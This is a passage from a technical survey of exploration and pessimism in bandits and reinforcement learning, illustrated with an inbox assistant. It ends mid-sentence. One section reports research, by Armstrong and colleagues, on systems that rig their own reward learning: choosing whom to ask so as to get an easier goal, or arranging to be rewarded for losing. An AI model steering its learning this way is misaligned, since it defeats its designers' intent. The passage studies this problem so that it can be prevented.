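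### Longer tasks

Osband and Van Roy compared optimism and posterior sampling on tasks where each action also affects the situation the system faces next. They used Markov decision processes with S states, A actions per state and episodes of H steps, after which the process restarts. An optimistic system plans as if the most favourable plausible model of the process were true, while posterior sampling draws one model per episode.

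They proved that posterior sampling's Bayesian regret is at most about twice the regret bound of any optimistic algorithm whose proof follows the standard pattern. They also argued that it should usually do much better, because the optimistic algorithms of the time were far too optimistic. One of these, UCRL2, keeps a separate confidence set for each state and action, so it can be optimistic about all of them at once. If a plan's value is the average of 100 independent quantities, each estimated with a standard error of 0.1, the standard error of the average is only 0.01, because the errors largely cancel. Raising every estimate by two standard errors raises the average by 0.2, but raising the average by two of its own standard errors, or 0.02, would already be fairly optimistic. Under posterior sampling, some of the 100 sampled values are too high and others too low, so these errors also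 largely cancel.

Osband and Van Roy demonstrated the effect with a process that moves at random to one of many states, each with a reward of 0 or 1. After 1,000 episodes of data, UCRL2's value estimates were badly wrong and got worse as the number of states grew, even when the algorithm was given the transition probabilities. Posterior sampling's estimates remained stable.

Their bound on posterior sampling's Bayesian regret is of order H√(SAT), where T is the total number of steps. The best earlier bound for any algorithm was of order HS√(AT), which is ten times as large with 100 states. They then simulated chains of N states where a system earns a reward only if it moves right at every step. Inefficient exploration takes on the order of 2^N episodes to find the reward. Learning time grew roughly as N⁵ for UCRL2 and N³ for posterior sampling, so doubling the chain's length multiplied it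 by about 32 for UCRL2 and 8 for posterior sampling. They chose these chains to be as hard as possible instead of drawing them from the prior, which makes the result more persuasive than a Bayesian average alone.

Osband and Van Roy compared posterior sampling only with optimistic algorithms from 2017 or earlier. They expected that someone could design a more efficient optimistic algorithm, but suspected that it would be too slow to compute. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees*, cite two algorithms, UCBVI and UCB-Advantage, that simply add bonuses for uncertainty. With enough episodes, the worst-case regret of both grows at the slowest possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Allowing for differences in notation, this is the rate √(HSAT) that Osband and Van Roy conjectured but did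 not prove for posterior sampling. The theoretical case for preferring posterior sampling in finite problems like these is therefore much weaker than it was.

### When the prior is wrong

Posterior sampling needs a prior, whereas an optimistic rule based on observed averages can work without one. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) studies the simplest case, with two actions and two hypotheses. In its example of a poor prior, one action gives a reward half the time under both hypotheses. The other does so slightly more often under the true hypothesis and slightly less often under the false one, so only this action provides evidence. If the prior gives the true hypothesis a small probability p, worst-case regret over T choices grows in proportion to √(T/p). Lowering p from one half to one in 200 makes it ten times as large. Liu and Li proved a matching lower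 bound, so a better analysis could not remove this dependence.

The inbox assistant can have the same problem. Suppose the familiar way has a known value of 0.6, and the prior probability that this person loves summaries is 1%. Posterior sampling then has a 1% chance of sending a summary each morning. Using the familiar way reveals nothing about summaries, so that chance stays the same until the assistant tries one. Even if this person would love summaries, there is a 74% chance that the assistant sends none in thirty mornings.

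Bad luck can make the truth look even less likely than it did at the start. Liu and Li show that the expected value of 1 divided by the posterior probability of the truth stays constant. With a 1% prior, that value is 100. The ratio falls to nearly 1 in runs where the system learns the truth, so in other runs it must rise above 100, which puts the probability of the truth below 1%. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) contrasts this with passive learning, where the effect of a wrong prior typically fades as data arrive. A system that has screened out an action collects no data that could correct its mistake.

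Small errors in the prior do limited damage over short periods. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) measure the error by the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors give to the same event. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, using the wrong prior lowers the expected total reward of posterior sampling by at most 2T²ε over T rounds. For an error of 0.01, the limit is 0.5 over five rounds and 18 over thirty. They also prove that, up to a constant factor, no smaller limit holds for all priors. Their example of a short task is a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves, so it has little time to correct its prior.

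These weaknesses motivated optimistic versions of posterior sampling. Tiapkin and colleagues' algorithm widens the posterior, draws many models instead of one and uses the most favourable draw for each state and action. The number of draws grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. With ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode and 1,000 episodes, the algorithm uses about 190 draws for a 95% guarantee. The guarantee holds for every environment in the class, not just on average over a prior, and matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

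If the inbox assistant made 190 draws and acted on the most favourable, a hypothesis with a 1% probability would appear among them 85% of the time. The 1% of people who like summaries would soon get one, but so would the 99% who dislike them.

### How posterior sampling balances exploring and exploiting

Regret bounds show that posterior sampling works, but they don't make clear what it is optimising. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, give an exact answer for two actions. Let m be the expected reward of whichever action is better, and let x be the expected reward of the system's mixture of the two. Posterior sampling always chooses the mixture that minimises

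(m − x)² + v × x.

The first term is the squared expected regret, which is lowest under the greedy rule. The second term makes a high immediate reward less attractive and so encourages exploration. Its weight v is the covariance between the difference in the two actions' rewards and a variable that equals +1 or −1 depending on which action is better. This weight is large when there is a lot of uncertainty about which action is better and a wrong choice would lose a lot of reward.

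In the inbox example, m is 0.678 and v is 0.230. The expression is smallest at x = 0.678 − 0.115 = 0.563, which means sending the summary on 37% of mornings. Larger stakes increase both terms but leave the 37% unchanged, which is consistent with posterior sampling, since it doesn't depend on the size of losses either.

Squared regret matters because it limits total regret. If the expected squared losses of all future rounds add up to a finite number Q, then regret over T rounds is at most √(QT). Posterior sampling keeps Q finite under mild conditions, so its regret grows no faster than √T. Qu and colleagues also show that this form of rule requires exactly the weight v. If a designer multiplies v by any number other than 1, then under some priors the system settles permanently on one action while the other might still be better.

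But posterior sampling does not minimise Q. In a simulation with two actions that each either succeed or fail, a policy designed to minimise Q had more than 30% less regret after 20 rounds. This is partly because posterior sampling keeps trying the second-best action even when the leading action is also the more informative one. Qu and colleagues fix this by setting v to zero in such cases. The formula also explains why the assistant keeps experimenting when the person is silent. The weight v depends on how uncertain the assistant is, not on whether acting could reduce that uncertainty, so it stays at 0.230 even though the assistant learns nothing.

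### Limits on losses while learning

Low total regret is compatible with heavy losses early on. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. If the default action earns μ₀ per round on average, the total expected reward after every round t must be at least

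(1 − α) × μ₀ × t,

where α is 0.1 in this example. Their algorithm finds the action with the highest upper bound, then uses lower bounds to check whether taking it could break the limit. If it could, the algorithm takes the default action, which adds αμ₀ to a budget for later experiments.

The inbox assistant's default is the familiar way, worth 0.6, so each ordinary morning adds 0.06 to the budget. A summary could be worth as little as 0, so the budget first allows one on the tenth morning. A few trials do not raise the lower bound on a summary's value above 0, so the assistant sends further summaries only on the twentieth and thirtieth mornings.

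Wu and colleagues compare this with a simpler method, which saves up a large enough budget before experimenting. The simpler method can multiply regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 17 in the inbox example. Theirs only adds a term proportional to K/(αμ₀), ignoring logarithmic factors, and they proved that some added regret of this kind is unavoidable. The system doesn't need to know μ₀ in advance, because it can learn it with little extra regret.

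The limit applies to the running total, so a long good record can offset one terrible morning. If a summary could be worth −10, the assistant would wait until the 177th morning to risk it, and could then use its whole budget on that one disaster. Some later work, including *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), instead requires the expected reward in every round to stay above a fixed share of the baseline. That paper assumes that the system knows both the baseline action and its reward. This knowledge may not extend to other actions because, as *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) notes, data from the baseline policy may identify rewards only for a limited range of actions.

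Russo and Van Roy suggest combining posterior sampling with a pessimistic filter. The system finds the action with the best worst case and samples only among actions whose worst case is almost as good. In the inbox example, the summary's lower bound is −0.10 and the alternative's is 0.50, so the assistant could send the summary only if its designer accepted a worst case 0.60 below the best available. Regret is then measured against the best permitted action, so it can be zero even if the assistant never tries something the person would love.

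### Optimism about reward, pessimism about harm

A designer can also measure harm separately from reward. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, give the example of an app whose notifications increase engagement but may annoy people so much that they opt out. Each action produces a reward and a cost, and its expected cost must stay below a limit τ in every round. Their algorithm is pessimistic about cost and optimistic about reward. It takes the action with the highest upper bound on reward among those whose highest plausible cost is within the limit.

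The system must know one safe action from the start, a requirement that Pacchiano and colleagues call "absolutely necessary". Without it, even the first choice could break the limit. If the designer knows that the action is safe but not exactly how far below the limit it is, *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) has the system repeat the action until it has a cautious estimate.

The safe action's cost also needs to be somewhat below the limit. Their bound on regret is proportional to 1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀), where r₀ and c₀ are the safe action's reward and cost, and τ is the limit. With a reward of 0.6 and a limit of 0.2, this factor is 5 if the safe action costs 0.1 and 21 if it costs 0.18.

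Even a safe action is not enough if the actions are unrelated, because the system learns nothing about a new action's cost by repeating the safe one, and trying the new action may break the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore assume that the system can blend a new action with the safe one in any proportion, and that reward and cost change proportionally. If the familiar way costs 0.1 and summaries might cost as much as 1, an assistant with a limit of 0.2 could start by summarizing about 11% of the mail each morning and increase this share as it learned that the cost was lower. The proof would not apply if the harm came from one crucial message, because that harm does not grow in proportion to the share of mail summarized.

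A weaker version of the limit applies only to the average over the system's random choices. It works for unrelated actions, because the assistant can summarize all the mail on 11% of mornings. The average cost is still at most 0.2, but on a day when a person receives a summary, the cost to them may be the full 1.

### Where the assumptions fail

All these guarantees assume that the system already knows the true reward or sees it with random noise that averages out to zero. Of their assumptions, this one fails most often under value uncertainty. Suppose a summary is worth 0.5 to a person who politely rates it 0.7, and the familiar way is worth 0.6 and gets an accurate rating. An algorithm with low regret will learn to send the summary almost every morning. Its regret measured by ratings is small, but the person loses 0.1 each day it does so. Limits on harm have the same weakness, since counting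 opt-outs from notifications misses people who are annoyed but stay. Systems that receive only comparisons between options, or no reward signal unless they ask, need different proofs.

The proofs also assume that the system can recover from its mistakes. A bandit problem offers the same actions again after every choice, and Osband and Van Roy's episodes return the system to the start. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024) state this assumption explicitly for tasks that never restart. They prove that both optimism and posterior sampling can achieve regret of order √T without violating a limit on total cost. The proofs assume that the system can eventually reach every state from every other state under any policy, that it already knows all rewards and costs, and that some policy stays strictly within the limit. Under a weaker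 condition on the states, they present an algorithm with regret and violations both of order T^(2/3). None of these results covers irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting newsletters instead of moving them into a folder.

Finally, the truth must be among the possibilities that the system considers. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so posterior sampling cannot identify a kind of person that its designer left out. Optimism based on simple averages needs only bounded rewards with a stable average for each action, but the average isn't stable when people change their minds or are still discovering what they like.

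## Proofs and simulations where preferences are learned only by asking

If a system never sees its reward, it cannot discover a mistake by making it. It has to ask people what they want, and each question takes time or uses up goodwill. This changes which decision rules work and how fast the system can learn with any of them.

### A problem in which asking never looks best

Jeon and Van Roy's main example, which they call a bandit alignment problem, has N actions. Each has its own unknown outcome rate φ and preference θ, and its expected reward is again φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ). At the start, every φ and θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The system sees the outcomes but never the rewards. Each action also has a question that the person answers "yes" with probability θ. Asking it gives a reward of −1 for that turn.

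As in the inbox example, posterior sampling and optimism never ask, because asking gives a reward of −1 and every ordinary action gives at least 0. Without answers, the expected reward of every ordinary action stays at one half. With 16 actions, the best one gives about 0.80 on average, so posterior sampling loses about 0.30 per turn and its regret grows linearly with time.

Jeon and Van Roy also state that posterior sampling keeps choosing uniformly at random among the actions. This is true before the first outcome but doesn't seem to be true afterwards. Suppose the system has learned that one action always produces outcome 1 and that two others do so half the time. The first action's reward equals θ, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and the other two have a reward of one half whatever the person prefers. The first is best with probability one half, and otherwise the other two tie for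 best. If the system breaks ties at random, it chooses the three actions with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Over time it would come to favour actions with extreme outcome rates, because their rewards depend most on the person's preference. The conclusion about regret still holds, since these actions also have an expected reward of one half, but the person's results vary more than under uniform choice.

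The same failure occurs in other problems. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) describes a toy spam filter that can classify an email or pay a small fee to see its true label. With a suitable prior, posterior sampling guesses at random forever, although paying for one label would be enough to learn the right answer. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. The system sees a coin's value only if it has first paid to press a button. An optimistic system begins with equally high estimates for both coins, skips the button and keeps collecting the nearer coin.

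A designer can repair posterior sampling by adding a separate rule for when to ask. Under the rule in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), the system requests a comparison only when the two highest expected rewards are close. In the bandit alignment problem, all expected rewards start at one half, so the system would ask immediately. Parisi and colleagues instead have the system occasionally try whatever it has tried least often. They prove that the system eventually learns the best policy if it can observe each reward truthfully in at least one situation. A later method in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) did better in simulations, even when each attempt to observe a reward carried a penalty and succeeded only 5% of the time.

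### How long to keep asking

Jeon and Van Roy prove that regret also grows linearly when the system asks many questions in a first phase of fixed length and then acts on the answers. They regard this as the current practice for aligning language models. However long the first phase is, the system may misjudge which action is best and then repeat the mistake forever. Asking at regular intervals also leads to linear regret, because a question every 100 turns adds an average of at least 0.01 to regret per turn for as long as the system runs.

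This result depends on fixing the length of the first phase without regard to how long the system will run. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, study a system that can pay a cost c to see the reward of its latest action. If two actions differ by Δ in average reward, telling them apart takes roughly 1/Δ² observations and so costs c/Δ². Choosing the wrong one for T rounds costs TΔ. The hardest case is where these two costs are equal, at Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), and the system then loses about

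c^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

whether it pays or guesses. Tucker and colleagues prove that no method can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. They also show that an ordinary bandit algorithm achieves it if the system pays for observations in a first phase proportional to (T/c)^(2/3) and then stops. The phase must be about 100 times as long for a million rounds as for a thousand.

The loss grows faster than √T, the rate in ordinary bandit problems. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Active Reinforcement Learning*. When rewards are visible, trying a slightly worse action loses only the small difference in reward, whereas asking to observe a reward subtracts the full c even when the two actions are almost equally good.

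Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, go further and prove that asking first and then committing to one action does at least as well as any other policy, provided the system can use the answers to decide when to stop asking. Their proof takes an arbitrary policy and moves all the rounds in which it asks to the front. The system then commits to one action, drawn at random from those the original policy would have taken in the rounds when it didn't ask. Because the system learns nothing in those rounds, the new policy collects the same evidence and has the same expected regret.

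The proof doesn't directly apply to the bandit alignment problem, where actions taken without asking about preferences still reveal outcomes. Krueger and colleagues note that a system may do best to learn how its environment works before choosing what to ask. For example, if the inbox assistant finds that a person never receives newsletters, it has no reason to ask how to file them.

### The information-ratio bound

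Jeon and Van Roy use Γ, the ratio that information-directed sampling minimises, to limit total regret. In any round, the expected regret equals √(Γ × information gained). Adding up the rounds and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

total regret ≤ √(sum of expected Γ over T rounds) × √(total information gained).

The second factor grows slowly because each further answer about the same preference adds less information than the one before. With M possible moves, counting both actions and questions, the total information is at most M ln(4T) nats.

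To limit the first factor, Jeon and Van Roy use the fact that information-directed sampling has the lowest possible ratio at every turn, so the ratio of any other rule is an upper limit on it. They choose a modified form of posterior sampling, which draws an action as usual but, with a small probability ε, asks about the action instead of taking it. A small ε yields little information and a large one wastes too many turns. With ε = √(M/T), when T exceeds M, they obtain

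regret ≤ √(33 ln(4T)) × (MT)^(3/4).

The average regret per turn therefore shrinks towards zero, which it never does under posterior sampling. But with 16 actions, M is 32, and the limit exceeds posterior sampling's actual loss for about the first four trillion turns.

The same argument gives a better rate if ε is set to (M/T)^(1/3). The last factor then changes from (MT)^(3/4) to M^(5/6) × T^(2/3), once T is at least 8M. The T^(2/3) growth agrees with *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020), which proves the same rate in T for this kind of rule in a broad class of problems with hidden rewards. No rule has a better worst-case rate for the harder problems in that class.

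Because these limits are so loose, Jeon and Van Roy's simulation is better evidence of practical performance. On ten random problems with 16 actions, they compared information-directed sampling with two systems that first explored for 3,200 and 16,000 turns, enough to try every action and question 100 and 500 times. On average, the regret of information-directed sampling grew roughly as √T, while that of the other two grew linearly. A question loses about 1.80 compared with the best action, and an uninformed action loses about 0.30, so the other two systems accumulated regret of roughly 3,400 and 17,000 before they began to use what they had learned. Even then, they had failed to identify the best action in a significant number of cases.

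Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that √T is the true rate. A rough calculation suggests that both this and a worst case of T^(2/3) can be right, because their regret is an average over random problems. After n questions, the system's estimates are off by about 1/√n. It chooses wrongly only if the two best actions are about that close, which has a probability of about 1/√n, and it then loses about 1/√n per turn. The expected loss per turn is therefore about 1/n, and the total regret, including the loss from asking, is about n + T/n. This is lowest at n = √T, where it is about 2√T.

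The simulation did not include a first phase matched to the horizon, such as Tucker and colleagues'. So it shows that information-directed sampling beats badly timed questions, but not that it beats asking first in general. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) adapts the rule to human feedback, to reduce the amount of feedback needed to train language models.

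### Choosing whom to ask

Jeon and Van Roy based their problem on the hidden-utility bandit, which Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues designed for systems that can learn from several people (*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, 2023). Each action produces an item, such as an apple or a banana, and the system receives the item's value but can't observe that value. Instead of acting, it can ask a teacher to compare two items. All the teachers value the items in the same way, but they differ in cost and in reliability, which is the β of the Bradley-Terry model. In both problems people only answer questions, unlike a mentor, who can also act on the system's behalf.

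A less reliable teacher can be more informative. In one example, a system recommends conferences to a student who values papers on applications at 8 and papers on benchmarks at 5. One conference has mostly application papers and another has mostly benchmark papers. The first is the better recommendation, but the second would be better if the student valued application papers at only 6. A nearly perfect teacher prefers application papers in both cases, so the system can't tell from the answers which case is true. A teacher with β = 0.5 would prefer them 82% of the time if the difference in value is 3 and 62% of the time if it is 1, so the system could learn the size of the difference by asking this teacher repeatedly.

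Freedman and colleagues' system plans ahead by simulating sequences of questions and actions. They tested it on 20 recommendation tasks of 1,000 steps, with 25 runs of each. It earned more reward than systems that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. But the comparison favoured it, because the other systems could ask only a teacher with β = 0.01, who picks the better of two options whose values differ by 3 just 50.75% of the time. Freedman's system could also ask a teacher with β = 50.

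In another test, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests of varying cost and accuracy, and the system had to decide which vaccine to give. A baseline that gave vaccines at random and never tested anybody scored slightly higher than the planner on average, probably because it avoided the cost of testing. But it never learned which vaccine worked best, and a score based only on the trial's participants leaves out how that knowledge would benefit later patients.

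### Hypotheses as voters

*Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* (Garrabrant, 2022) defends posterior sampling as a fair vote. Each hypothesis votes for the action that would be best if it were true, and the system chooses each action with a probability equal to its share of the vote, weighted by the hypotheses' probabilities. These shares maximise a geometric mean. If hypotheses with a total probability of 37% favour the summary and the rest favour the familiar way, a system that sends the summary with probability p gives the first group its choice with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The weighted geometric mean of the two is

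p^0.37 × (1 − p)^0.63,

which is highest at p = 0.37.

Voting prevents a hypothesis from gaining influence just because it predicts an enormous reward. Under the greedy rule, a hypothesis with a one-in-a-million chance of being true can determine the choice if its stakes are high enough. Voting also encourages learning. Garrabrant imagines a false hypothesis in which some useful action leads to being eaten by wolves. If this hypothesis has enough weight, an agent following the greedy rule never takes the action and so never learns that there are no wolves. An agent using posterior sampling sometimes takes it and finds out. But because posterior sampling disregards stakes, it also ignores a small chance of disaster, so this defence is persuasive only if the feared danger is not real.

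Garrabrant also assumes that the system knows its goal and gets good feedback on it, and describes the second assumption as a substantial philosophical one. Neither assumption holds in the bandit alignment problem, where the vote for asking is always zero. Each hypothesis fully specifies what the person wants, so if it were true, there would be nothing to ask about. Asking is valuable only because the system doesn't know which hypothesis is true, and a vote among the best actions under each hypothesis doesn't count this value.

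A comment on the essay gives a sharper objection. Suppose a lock has a six-digit combination. A correct guess is worth 10, a wrong guess is worth 1 and passing is worth 9. Each of the million possible combinations is a hypothesis that favours a different guess, and none favours passing. Posterior sampling therefore always guesses, for an expected reward of 1.000009, when it could get 9 by passing. If the system learns from each failure, it needs about 500,000 guesses to open the lock, and by then it has earned about 4 million less than it would have by passing. Since each later correct guess earns only 1 more than passing, it needs another 4 million rounds to catch up.

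The comment also describes a version in which passing reveals whether a guess was correct, so guessing provides no extra information. In this version, posterior sampling still guesses, while information-directed sampling would always pass. In the original version, information-directed sampling would guess on one eighth of the rounds because it learns nothing by passing, and those guesses would be wasteful for most practical horizons.

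A commenter in the same discussion accepts that posterior sampling behaves this way, and points to its good long-run guarantees. The result depends on how the designer divides up the uncertainty. If the designer treats the combination as chance within a single hypothesis, passing is the best choice under that hypothesis and the problem disappears. The designer of a system that serves people must similarly choose whether to treat "people like this vary" as one hypothesis or many, and the data may not settle which is right.

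### When the system can influence the answers

The case for asking depends on answers revealing preferences without changing them. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study systems whose choices can affect what they learn. Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

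A learning process is called riggable if the system's actions can change the average result of its learning, and unriggable if they cannot. An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program can arrange to be rewarded when its opponent wins. It will do so, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The process is still unriggable, because white and black remain equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded. A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the correct reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the system's actions merely help to discover.

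Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid world where each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward and the mother's answer counts as the truth. The standard system adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. If it has asked neither, it tries to maximize the average of the two rewards.

| What the parents say | What the standard system does | Its true reward | Best achievable |
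|---|---|---|---|
| Both certain to say "doctor" | avoids asking and goes for the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother certain to say "banker", father "doctor" | walks to the mother for an answer it can predict | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | asks the father because he is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case the system calculates its score as 4.9, because it counts the money at half its value to a banker, and asking would lower that score.

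Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the correct reward as the one the system would have learned under a fixed default policy, such as going straight to the mother. The system can then gain nothing by asking someone else or refusing to ask. They compare this to telling the system to pursue whatever goal people would have written down if they had never switched it on. However, the designer has to choose the default policy, and the system has to estimate what would have happened under it.

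Information-directed sampling has no built-in protection of this kind. In Jeon and Van Roy's problem, the learning is uninfluenceable because θ is fixed from the start and the answers depend only on θ. Any agent that updates its beliefs correctly would have the same protection there. Before it asks a question, its expected belief after the answer equals its current belief, so it cannot expect its choice of question to shift its beliefs towards an easier goal.

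That protection disappears if the system misunderstands how its questions affect people. Suppose 95% of people who love summaries say "yes" to a leading question about them, and so do 85% of people who hate them. An assistant that starts at 50% and uses these figures moves to 53% after a "yes" and 25% after a "no". Since 90% of people say "yes", its average belief stays at 50%. If it wrongly assumes the figures are 80% and 20%, it moves to 80% after a "yes" and 20% after a "no", and its average belief rises to 74%. It also overestimates the information in the answer about thirteenfold, so information-directed sampling might well choose this question over a neutral one.

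A question can also change what the person wants, and then there is no fixed θ to discover. The counterfactual definition would still give the system a fixed goal, but it would exclude changes of mind that the person endorses. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance.

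## Proofs and simulations about deciding from a fixed record

In offline or batch learning, a developer uses old ratings or comparisons to choose a policy, then releases it without collecting more data. The system can't see the results of its choices or ask anyone about them. Researchers usually measure the loss by simple regret because the policy is chosen only once, although a person may have to live with it every day.

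### Why overestimated actions get chosen

Suppose the inbox assistant has a record of ratings, each equal to the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The record contains thousands of ratings of the familiar way, so their average is very close to its true value of 0.6. It also contains one rating for each of ten alternatives, each with a true value of 0.5. A greedy rule that compares observed averages picks an alternative if any of the ten ratings exceeds 0.6, which has a 99% chance of happening. The highest of the ten is 0.96 on average, so the developer expects a large improvement, but the person gets slightly worse service.

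No single rating is biased. The bias comes from choosing the highest one, as Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain. Let m(a) be the observed average of action a and μ(a) its true average. If the greedy rule takes action a and the best action is a*, then

loss ≤ [m(a) − μ(a)] + [μ(a*) − m(a*)].

The second bracket averages zero, because which action is truly best doesn't depend on the errors in the record. The first does not, because an error that inflates an action's estimate also makes the rule more likely to choose it. Jin and colleagues call this link between error and choice a spurious correlation. In the inbox example, the first bracket averages about 0.46. Actions with few observations have the largest errors, so they are the most likely to look best by chance.

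Optimism makes the problem worse. A bonus of two standard deviations adds 0.6 to each alternative's estimate and almost nothing to the familiar way's. Because the record is fixed, no new results can lower an estimate that is too high, so the mistake is permanent. A pessimistic rule subtracts the 0.6 instead, so an alternative is chosen only if its rating is above 1.2, which reduces the chance of a wrong choice from 99% to about 9%.

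A good prior also protects against this error. Suppose the assistant knows from other people that such alternatives have values averaging 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Bayes' rule then gives a single noisy rating a tenth of the weight, so a rating of 0.96 raises the estimate to only 0.55. If the posterior is accurate and only the average reward matters, no rule can beat choosing the option with the highest posterior mean, because a different choice now could not improve any later decision. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) also questions the use of lower confidence bounds when a prior is available. It derives tight upper bounds on Bayesian regret and proves that a method which minimises them outperforms choosing the option with the highest lower bound. The case for pessimism therefore depends on the prior being untrustworthy, or on caring more about bad outcomes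 than about the average.

### A guarantee that depends on the best action

The basic guarantee for pessimism takes one line to prove. Suppose every true average lies within b(a) of the observed one, and let L(a) = m(a) − b(a) be the lower bound. If the system takes the action a with the highest lower bound, then

μ(a*) − μ(a) ≤ μ(a*) − L(a) ≤ μ(a*) − L(a*) ≤ 2b(a*).

The first step holds because the lower bound of a is valid, and the second because a has the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about the best action, however little data the record has on the other actions. The matching argument for optimism bounds the loss by 2b(a), twice the uncertainty about the action taken, and an optimistic rule tends to choose actions for which this is large.

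In the original inbox example, two standard deviations are 0.1 for the familiar way and 0.6 for the summary. If the familiar way is better, a pessimistic assistant loses at most 0.2. If the summary is better, the limit is 1.2, which guarantees nothing because no loss can exceed 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same proof works with any other action in place of a*, so a pessimistic system does nearly as well as the best of the well-documented options, even if an undocumented one would have been better still.

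Jin and colleagues extend the argument to tasks with H steps. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it estimates the value of every action from the record, subtracts a penalty Γ for uncertainty and takes the action with the highest remaining value. The penalty is the bonus that an optimistic algorithm would add, with its sign reversed. If the penalties are valid bounds on the estimation error, then

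loss ≤ 2 × (sum of the expected penalties along the path of the best policy).

Earlier proofs generally assumed that the record covered every situation and action reasonably well. This proof requires good coverage only of the situations the best policy would reach. If a constant share of the K recorded episodes provides that coverage, and rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on their bound by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

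The proof allows whoever collected the record to have chosen actions for any reason, even to mislead the system, but it requires the rewards and transitions to come from the same process that the system will face. This condition is doubtful when the uncertainty is about what people want, because polite ratings and changes in taste both violate it, even if the record covers summaries well.

### Pessimism about comparisons

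Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extend this guarantee to records of human comparisons. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that an option's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights. The plain method finds the weights that make the recorded answers most probable, then picks the option with the highest estimated reward. Their pessimistic method considers all weights reasonably consistent with the answers and picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across those weights is highest.

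With n comparisons, the loss of the pessimistic method is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

constant × (coverage term) × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n).

The coverage term is small when the comparisons have tested the features that distinguish the best policy. A matching lower bound rules out any faster rate. The constant grows exponentially with the largest possible reward difference, because when the difference is large, people almost always give the same answer, which reveals little about how strongly they feel.

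Zhu and colleagues give an example with four options in which the plain method fails. In the inbox case, the assistant can archive all the mail, which this person values at −1, and it can add a list of the day's meetings, worth 0.1. The four options are archiving with the list (−0.9), archiving alone (−1), neither (0) and the list alone (0.1). The record contains many comparisons between archiving with and without the list, but only one between archiving alone and doing neither. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person has a 27% chance of giving the misleading answer to that one comparison. If this happens, the plain method concludes that archiving is desirable, and the person loses about 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for any number of comparisons, because more questions about the list don't correct a mistake about archiving.

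Because the single answer may have been misleading, the pessimistic method assigns both archiving options a very low worst-case value. With enough data about the list, it chooses the list alone.

This success depends on the choice of reference. Comparisons identify only differences in reward, so a worst case has to be relative to some reference, and the calculation above uses "neither". Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the features that occur most often in the data. In their own example, these are the features of archiving alone, which appears in every comparison. Relative to that reference, the uncertain step is to stop archiving, since one answer cannot rule out that the person likes archiving. A designer who followed the rule of thumb would therefore make the assistant cautious about the wrong thing. The pessimistic method would archive and add the list, for a loss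 of 1 however the person answered, whereas the plain method makes this mistake only 27% of the time. The theorem still holds, because coverage measured from the new reference is poor.

For a neural network, nobody can compute the set of plausible weights exactly. Zhu and colleagues point to approximations, including a penalty for moving away from the original language model, and regard their analysis as a theoretical reason to use that penalty. Experiments are needed to show whether such approximations, or ensembles of reward models, work in practice.

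### Why no rule wins everywhere

Xiao and colleagues challenge the idea that theory has settled the matter in favour of pessimism. They proved that their index, an action's observed average plus α/√n for n observations, has nearly the same worst-case guarantee for every moderate α. Whether the rule is optimistic, greedy or pessimistic, the loss is at most

12 × √(ln(k/δ) / smallest n),

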